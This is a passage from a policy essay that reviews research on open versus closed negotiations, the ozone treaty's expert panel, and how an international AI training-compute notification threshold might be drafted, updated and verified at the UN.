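Negotiators often argue that they can compromise only in private. *Open-door or closed-door?* (Stasavage, 2004) uses a game-theoretic model to predict that bargaining in public leads to more uncompromising positions, more polarised debate and more frequent breakdowns than bargaining in private. One reason, according to a related model in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, is that less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to look skilled when the people they represent can watch.

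A rival theory, popular among political philosophers, holds that publicity makes people appeal to the common good. In *Deliberation behind closed doors*, Naurin (2007) tested it on business lobbyists, using scenarios put to lobbying consultants in Brussels and Stockholm and previously confidential lobbying letters. Industry lobbyists pressed their own interests harder in public than in private. Even in private, successful lobbyists relied on arguments rather than threats and promises. In *Public deliberation — a contradiction in terms?*, Naurin points out that meetings between lobbyists and officials are not real decision-making, so the results may not carry over to negotiators.

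*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) measured whether outcomes were correct, which neither the models nor the lobbying study did. It reports a laboratory experiment with 132 students in Zurich. In each round, two players voted on whether a hidden jar was red or blue. Each had a one in four chance of being told the answer, and otherwise got a clue that was right 55% of the time. They could exchange information before voting. A third player, the observer, estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed, and voters earned more when the estimate was higher.

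The group chose red only if both players voted for it. Blue was therefore the default, like a treaty text that governments can change only by consensus.

| What the observer saw | Errors when blue was right | Errors when red was right | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Each player's vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The votes and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

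Judging by the standard errors, the overall gap between secrecy and full openness could easily be due to chance, but the gaps in the two middle columns are too large for that. Under full openness, players who changed sides after the discussion risked looking badly informed, so they had a reason to stick with their first answer even if they now doubted it. That made it harder to agree on red, which was a disadvantage when red was right and an advantage when it was wrong.

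Privacy helped most when one player knew the answer was red and the other had a misleading clue. Every such pair answered correctly in private. When neither player knew the answer and their clues conflicted, private discussion did little better than a coin toss. Two students discussing a jar are very different from 41 governments negotiating an export control list, but if negotiators behave at all similarly, meeting in private helps them only when someone in the room already has the relevant knowledge. The Wassenaar members met in closed session both when they adopted the faulty definition and when they corrected it, and outside specialists took part only in the talks on the correction.

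Evidence from a real committee is more favorable to openness. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) uses text analysis to study the committee that sets US interest rates before and after its discussions became more open to the public in 1993. Members became more disciplined, for instance in how they prepared, but also more inclined to conform, and the gain in discipline seems to have been the larger effect. The study covers how members spoke and influenced one another, so it doesn't establish that they set better interest rates.

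Closed talks can also be worse for people who aren't there. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of World Trade Organization disputes, argues that private consultations let governments strike deals at other countries' expense. *Transparency Versus Back-Room Deals in Bargaining*, an experiment by Agranov and Tergiman, found that players competing for favours used private channels to make backroom deals, and that making all communication public led to more equal outcomes. Both studies are about who gains rather than about accuracy.

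Secrecy may discourage officials from taking outside advice. In a survey experiment with 1,659 Swedish politicians, Martinsson (2025) found that they were less willing to cooperate closely with interest groups when the cooperation lacked transparency. But opening the formal meeting doesn't guarantee that the real discussion happens there. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, a paper on international talks, describes the worry that negotiators will move to a more obscure venue.

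### A check from the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a useful comparison because its technical advisers include people from industry. Before it had such advisers, governments struggled to check what companies told them. Issues in Science and Technology's *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change* describes two earlier American studies of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in products such as refrigerators and spray cans. Both studies relied partly on industry surveys and interviews. One concluded that the United States could cut CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and the other put the limit at 50%. People who wanted deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to show that the companies were wrong.

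The article credits the treaty's technology panel with helping to overcome this problem. It was one of four expert panels whose first reports came out in 1989. According to UNEP, the reports together reflected the judgement of several hundred experts from 21 developed and nine developing countries, and were extensively peer reviewed. In 1990 developed countries agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, so the earlier estimates had been far too low.

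Today's panel has no power over the treaty's wording. UNEP's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* allows it to present technical and economic information, and to make recommendations on request, but not to recommend policy or judge national plans. Members renew their public declarations of interest every year. One committee co-chair, for example, declares on a form published by UNEP that she advises both governments and industry as a consultant. Anyone who doubts her advice on a product can look up that interest, whereas an NGO had to request the form under the biodiversity convention.

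The ozone panel counts somewhat against the claim about drafting, because its experts appear to have improved the rules without writing them. Unlike observers at the cybercrime talks, they had a standing request from governments to answer particular questions. The panel's experience also suggests that using industry's knowledge works better when specialists have to defend their estimates to one another than when a researcher collects each company's view separately.

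But the panel deserves only part of the credit. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes began long before the treaty and made it easier for governments to act. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005) emphasises the chemical companies DuPont and ICI, which influenced governments' positions and moved from opposing a binding agreement to supporting one. A technology panel's work would have been harder if the largest producers had still opposed the treaty.

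### Weaknesses of the comparison

Eleven texts are too few to separate the effects of admission rules, voting rules, subject and timing. Some of the texts also aren't independent. For example, the same specialist worked on both hacking texts, and the same scientist leads the AI safety report and co-chairs the UN panel. Scientific reports contain statistics that can be wrong, while a political declaration may contain none, so a "good" rating on facts means much less for the UN cyber reports than for the IPCC.

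Most of these cases are also well known because something went wrong or people argued about it. An error in a technical annex that specialists corrected informally would leave little for a researcher to find. Tallberg and colleagues show that the choice of cases can affect the conclusions. Earlier research had concentrated on the UN, the EU and the big economic organisations, and concluded that international bodies were opening up because of a growing belief in participation. That explanation received only limited support in their broader random sample. Governments' need for outside help, the share of democracies among the members and worries about sovereignty explained more of the variation in openness.

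Those worries about sovereignty are the most serious problem for the four claims, because they can affect both the admission rules and the text. Governments that want to protect their freedom to run cyber operations have reason to exclude critics and to keep the wording vague. The wording might therefore have been vague even if every applicant had been admitted. In the chemical weapons talks, the main powers wanted a treaty they could verify, so they had reason to work with industry and to accept detailed rules.

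Comparing a negotiation before and after a change reduces this problem. The drafts of the chemical weapons treaty before and after the trial inspections are probably the best example, because governments' broad aims stayed much the same while they learned how real plants worked. The Wassenaar correction is less clear-cut, because the US government had already decided that the old wording was wrong before the specialists joined its team.

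## Designing a forum on advanced AI

Governments might one day agree to notify each other before anyone in their territory starts a very large AI training run. Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations on data. Drafters would probably set the threshold for "very large" by the number of calculations, which specialists count in FLOP (floating-point operations). The clause could be a single sentence, but it would depend on technical facts that few diplomats know.

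*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would ban the largest training runs, measured by computation. It says a limit on what models can do would be better, but it uses computation because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

### What the drafters would need to know

| Fact | Who knows it |
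|---|---|
| How much computation the largest runs use | Developers; outsiders can estimate it |
| What a model trained with that much can do | Developers and the groups that test models |
| How fast developers are learning to do more with less | Developers; researchers, from public data |
| Where the large clusters of AI chips are | Chip makers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies |
| Whether anyone could check a notification | Hardware engineers |
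| How many AI chips are at secret military sites | The government concerned |

A government may refuse to share the last of these facts. Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026) that even a state that honestly tracks its own chips has to convince its rivals that it does, which is difficult if some of the chips are at sensitive military sites. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development.

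Specialists also disagree about where to set the threshold for training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight published proposals. Four leave the threshold open, and the other four would ban training above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

The drafters would also have to decide which computation to count. Developers often use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an article from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an early distilled model that kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. If the clause counted only the final run, a developer could copy much of an existing model's ability without notifying anyone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists other ways around a threshold, such as modifying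 an existing model or splitting a run between places that report separately. It also warns that existing reporting rules came with no independent technical means of checking the figures.

### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) attributes to Epoch AI an often-quoted estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, the requirement would fall by a factor of about 23 (2^4.5) in three years. If governments set the right threshold for a certain capability and left it alone for that long, it would end up about 23 times too high.

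Several recent estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale and found that the requirement was falling about sixfold a year. At that rate, the threshold would be 216 times too high after three years. In the February 2026 Epoch AI article, Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, which would make the threshold 1,000 times too high over the same period. His estimate includes later stages of training that earlier estimates did not fully capture.

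Ho acknowledges the uncertainty, and his range of 2 to 50 times a year implies an error by a factor of 8 to 125,000 after three years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a much lower estimate of about 2.1 times a year, or roughly 9 times over three years. It attributes most of the gains to techniques that help more in larger runs, so developers with small clusters may benefit less than the average suggests. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate that would imply an error by a factor of 216,000, though it depends partly on subjective weights.

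Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computation used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would be 125-fold over three years. A fixed computation threshold would therefore cover more and more routine runs, while missing efficient models with the ability that worried the drafters.

The drafters would have to decide which of these problems matters more. If the clause is meant to warn of the most advanced models of the day, the threshold should rise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes national thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP in this way. The threshold should fall if the clause is meant to warn of a particular dangerous ability. Unless the treaty states the clause's purpose, whoever later revises the threshold won't know whether to raise or lower it.

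For a threshold that should fall, the table shows the error after delays like those in earlier agreements.

| Time until correction | Times too high, halving every eight months | Times too high, falling tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 3 | 10 |
| 19 months, as for listing the Novichoks | 5 | 38 |
| Three years | 23 | 1,000 |
| Four years, as for the Wassenaar controls | 64 | 10,000 |
| Eight years, as for the Doha Amendment | 4,096 | 100 million |

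Nobody knows whether either trend will last for eight years, but even the yearly errors are large.

### The clause under three procedures

If only governments negotiated the clause, the American and Chinese delegations could get figures from their own developers, and most other countries would have to trust those figures. The counting rule would be the easiest part to get wrong. An official who has never trained a model might assume a training run is one continuous job in one building, but developers train in stages and may use several sites. If the treaty itself set the threshold, correcting it would probably require ratification and could take years.

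Open attendance would give specialists a chance to notice such a mistake in the draft. But if any government could exclude any applicant, some of the most useful specialists might not get in. A government with an undeclared cluster, for example, would have reason to keep out researchers who track AI chips, and the United States and China might block each other's developers. The harm from excluding specialists might also be easier to see than in the UN cyber talks, because a clause with a number and a definition is much easier to get wrong than a general report. Specialists who were admitted would still need a government to propose their wording.

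A third option is for governments to agree on the duty to notify and its purpose, then have a separate expert group draft a technical annex with the threshold, the counting rule and the reporting form. The group would review the annex every year, and changes would take effect after 90 days unless a set number of governments objected. A mistake could then last about 15 months. At a tenfold yearly fall, the threshold would by then be about 18 times too high.

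This would probably produce the most accurate clause, but it would give the experts a lot of power, so the choice of members would matter more. The group also could not make a government reveal a secret data centre.

### Objections to applicants, and public interests

A forum that lets governments object to applicants could at least require written reasons, let the applicant reply, and allow the other governments to vote to admit the applicant anyway. Requiring reasons would not be enough by itself, since persuasion failed in the cyber talks.

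About a third of governments can keep an applicant out under either the one-third rule in the climate talks or a two-thirds vote to override an objection. But an override vote requires the applicant's supporters to find allies, whereas the one-third rule leaves that to its opponents. Many governments would rather abstain than offend a powerful country over a research institute, so allowing a simple majority to override an objection, without counting abstentions, would be more likely to work.

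Governments that use their vetoes will probably reply that no state should have to negotiate in front of an organisation it considers hostile, and that some reasons for a veto depend on secret intelligence. The concern about intelligence is reasonable, and a government could explain such a reason to the chair in private. The objection to hostile organisations is less convincing, because the objecting government could still block the text if the forum decided by consensus. But if a major AI power threatened to leave, other governments might understandably decide that one institute's seat wasn't worth that country's departure.

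People who write or review the annex should also publish their interests. For AI, naming their employer isn't enough, because a professor might own shares in a developer, use computing time that it donated, or depend on a foundation that it funded.

Some good candidates may dislike having strangers read about their finances, so the form could list each interest without the amount. The ozone treaty's technology panel recruits industry specialists who make public declarations, so publication evidently doesn't deter everyone. A more serious worry is that governments would use the forms as an excuse to exclude people they disliked for other reasons. To make that harder, the forum could decide in advance which interests disqualify someone from drafting.

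### Company staff and confidential data

Developers' employees know many of the facts that the drafters need, but their employers have a stake in where the threshold is set. A company that trains with unusually little computation, for instance, could benefit from a high threshold because its models would be exempt from notification while similar models from less efficient rivals would not. An employee who helped write the annex might favour such a threshold, perhaps sincerely believing it to be right.

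It would be safer to hear AI company employees as witnesses and leave the drafting to people without a direct stake. The main drawback is that witnesses answer only the questions they get, and an outsider may not know to ask whether a new training method has made the counting rule obsolete. The group could reduce this problem by showing witnesses the full draft and publishing their comments. It should also question several companies together, including Chinese ones, because competitors have the knowledge and the motive to correct one another.

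Some of the evidence will have to stay confidential. Even a notification reveals sensitive information, since the date and size of a training run suggest when a strong new model might appear. Developers may also fear that anyone who inspects their records will learn how they train their models.

The best approach is to ask developers for as little information as possible. To check a notification, an inspector mainly needs to know how many chips the developer used, for how long and how intensively. Setting the threshold requires more sensitive evidence, such as test results and the company's own estimates of efficiency. Experts could read this evidence on the company's premises and publish only their conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. A second team should check the same material.

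The United States and China might both refuse to let foreigners see such records. Each could instead have a national institute check the country's own developers and send the other country a summary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well states can tell if others are complying, and a rival's summary may not reassure them much. But each government would at least have to collect the figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats a 2023 US order, which required developers to report large training runs, as proof that such reporting is practical. Another order revoked it in January 2025.

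*The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) calls for the Dialogue to build clearer expectations of governments and leading AI companies, including mandatory disclosures and enforceable limits. It acknowledges that the Dialogue has no legal authority to enforce commitments. For now, a UN forum could only ask developers for data, so its experts would depend on companies' goodwill or on national laws.

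### Advisers and trial runs

A delegate from a country with no large data centres may have no way to judge whether 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP is the better threshold. The UN already helps some people from developing countries attend the Dialogue. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry as contributors. But travel grants don't help delegates understand a technical annex.

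A permanent pool of advisers for small delegations to choose from would probably help more. An adviser might put their own priorities, or a donor's, ahead of the country's. Governments could limit that risk by publishing who pays the advisers and letting each country dismiss its own. A delegation without an adviser would have to rely on figures from larger countries or companies, so it would be no more independent.

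Governments could also test the counting rule before adopting it. Several developers would apply the draft rule to training runs they had already finished, and a second team would separately count the computation for the same runs. The sample should include difficult cases, such as a distilled model and a run spread over two countries. If the two totals differed by a factor of five, the drafters would know that the rule was unclear.

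Some negotiators would object to the delay. If the appropriate threshold fell tenfold each year, one chosen before a six-month trial would be about three times too high by the end. Governments could avoid this by running the trial while they negotiated the rest of the treaty and choosing the threshold last. Like the practice inspections at chemical plants, the trial would be a weak test of whether inspectors could catch cheating.

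### An annex that governments can change quickly

Some published proposals allow for quick changes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have its technical body follow trends in AI and adjust the thresholds. *Article IV* of a similar draft treaty would let an executive council exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles by a two-thirds vote, so no single member could block an exemption. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also recommends a mechanism for updating any threshold, and says that crossing the threshold should trigger further scrutiny rather than settle whether a model is dangerous.

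The main objection to a fast route is that a parliament could ratify one threshold and later find its country bound by another. To address this, the treaty could limit how far the threshold may move in a year and let a country opt out of a change. Other parties might then stop sending notifications to a country that opted out, because it would no longer report the same runs. Companies could also use a fast route to get a rule loosened. Publishing the evidence for every change would make this easier to spot, but wouldn't always prevent it.

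The estimates are too uncertain to write a formula into the treaty, such as an automatic tenfold cut each year, though governments might prefer that to yearly arguments. After three years, the threshold would be 125 times too high if the true rate was fiftyfold a year, or 125 times too low if it was twofold, in which case developers would have to report many unimportant runs. A formula would be more useful as a fallback for years when governments couldn't agree, probably with a smaller cut.

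Even a threshold that experts update every year may eventually stop working. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that with a threefold yearly improvement, a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett expects limits on computation to become infeasible if a single consumer chip is ever enough to train a dangerous model.

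Developers can also make a model more capable by letting it run for longer after training, which a training threshold doesn't measure. The annex should therefore allow a second trigger for notification, such as a worrying result on a safety test. This notification would come after training, but it would still be better than none.

### What is still open before May 2027

The UN consultations on AI are very unlikely to produce a notification clause, because they are meant to settle priorities, but they could prepare for one. At the first Dialogue, according to a United Nations transcript, Secretary-General António Guterres stressed the importance of common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to verify them. Governments could make measuring training computation a priority and ask the UN's scientific panel for a short brief on it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference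 and modalities* (2025) allows the panel to set up working groups and consult outside experts informally.

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, on 3 and 4 May 2027, are Mutryce Agatha Williams and Jihoon Cha, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) says that the roadmap, the themes, the way the consultations run and what they produce have yet to take shape. The UN also sets the format and registration rules separately for each Dialogue. Several choices that could affect technical accuracy therefore remain open:

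- whether outsiders may attend the consultations, and whether they can see drafts
- whether the Panel will check technical wording before governments agree on it
- whether the UN will invite comments on a draft text as well as on general themes
- whether governments will be able to object to applicants, which the resolution doesn't provide for
- whether small delegations will get technical advice as well as travel money

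On the fourth question, the co-chairs would do best not to add an override vote, which would improve a system with vetoes but is unnecessary in a forum without them.

Campaign groups have asked mostly for better access to the Dialogue. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions call for more online and regional consultations, help with visas, and a way for people to contribute if they can't attend or don't get to speak. Aneja and Gupta want formal routes for evidence from civil society and affected communities to shape the Dialogue's findings and recommendations. They also propose regular regional meetings with the resources to influence its priorities. These changes could bring in knowledge about how AI affects people in places that developers rarely visit, but they would do less to correct a technical definition unless participants also saw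 the draft.

More written comments alone may not help much either. The UN received 1,532 submissions before the first Dialogue, and a specialist's warning about one definition could be overlooked among them. It would be more useful to publish the draft common understandings a few weeks before governments settle them and ask for corrections to particular sentences. Some negotiators will worry that publicity makes compromise harder, but the co-chairs could reduce that problem by not revealing which government proposed which wording.

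The biggest obstacle to a notification clause at the UN is probably political. Aneja and Gupta criticise the United States' absence from the Geneva meeting, and without American participation the clause would not cover many of the world's largest training runs. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) warns that including every country gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything substantial. The clause might therefore have a better chance in the US–China dialogue. The UN's experts could still publish a counting rule for the two governments to adopt, much as the Council of Europe adopted the OECD's definition of AI.
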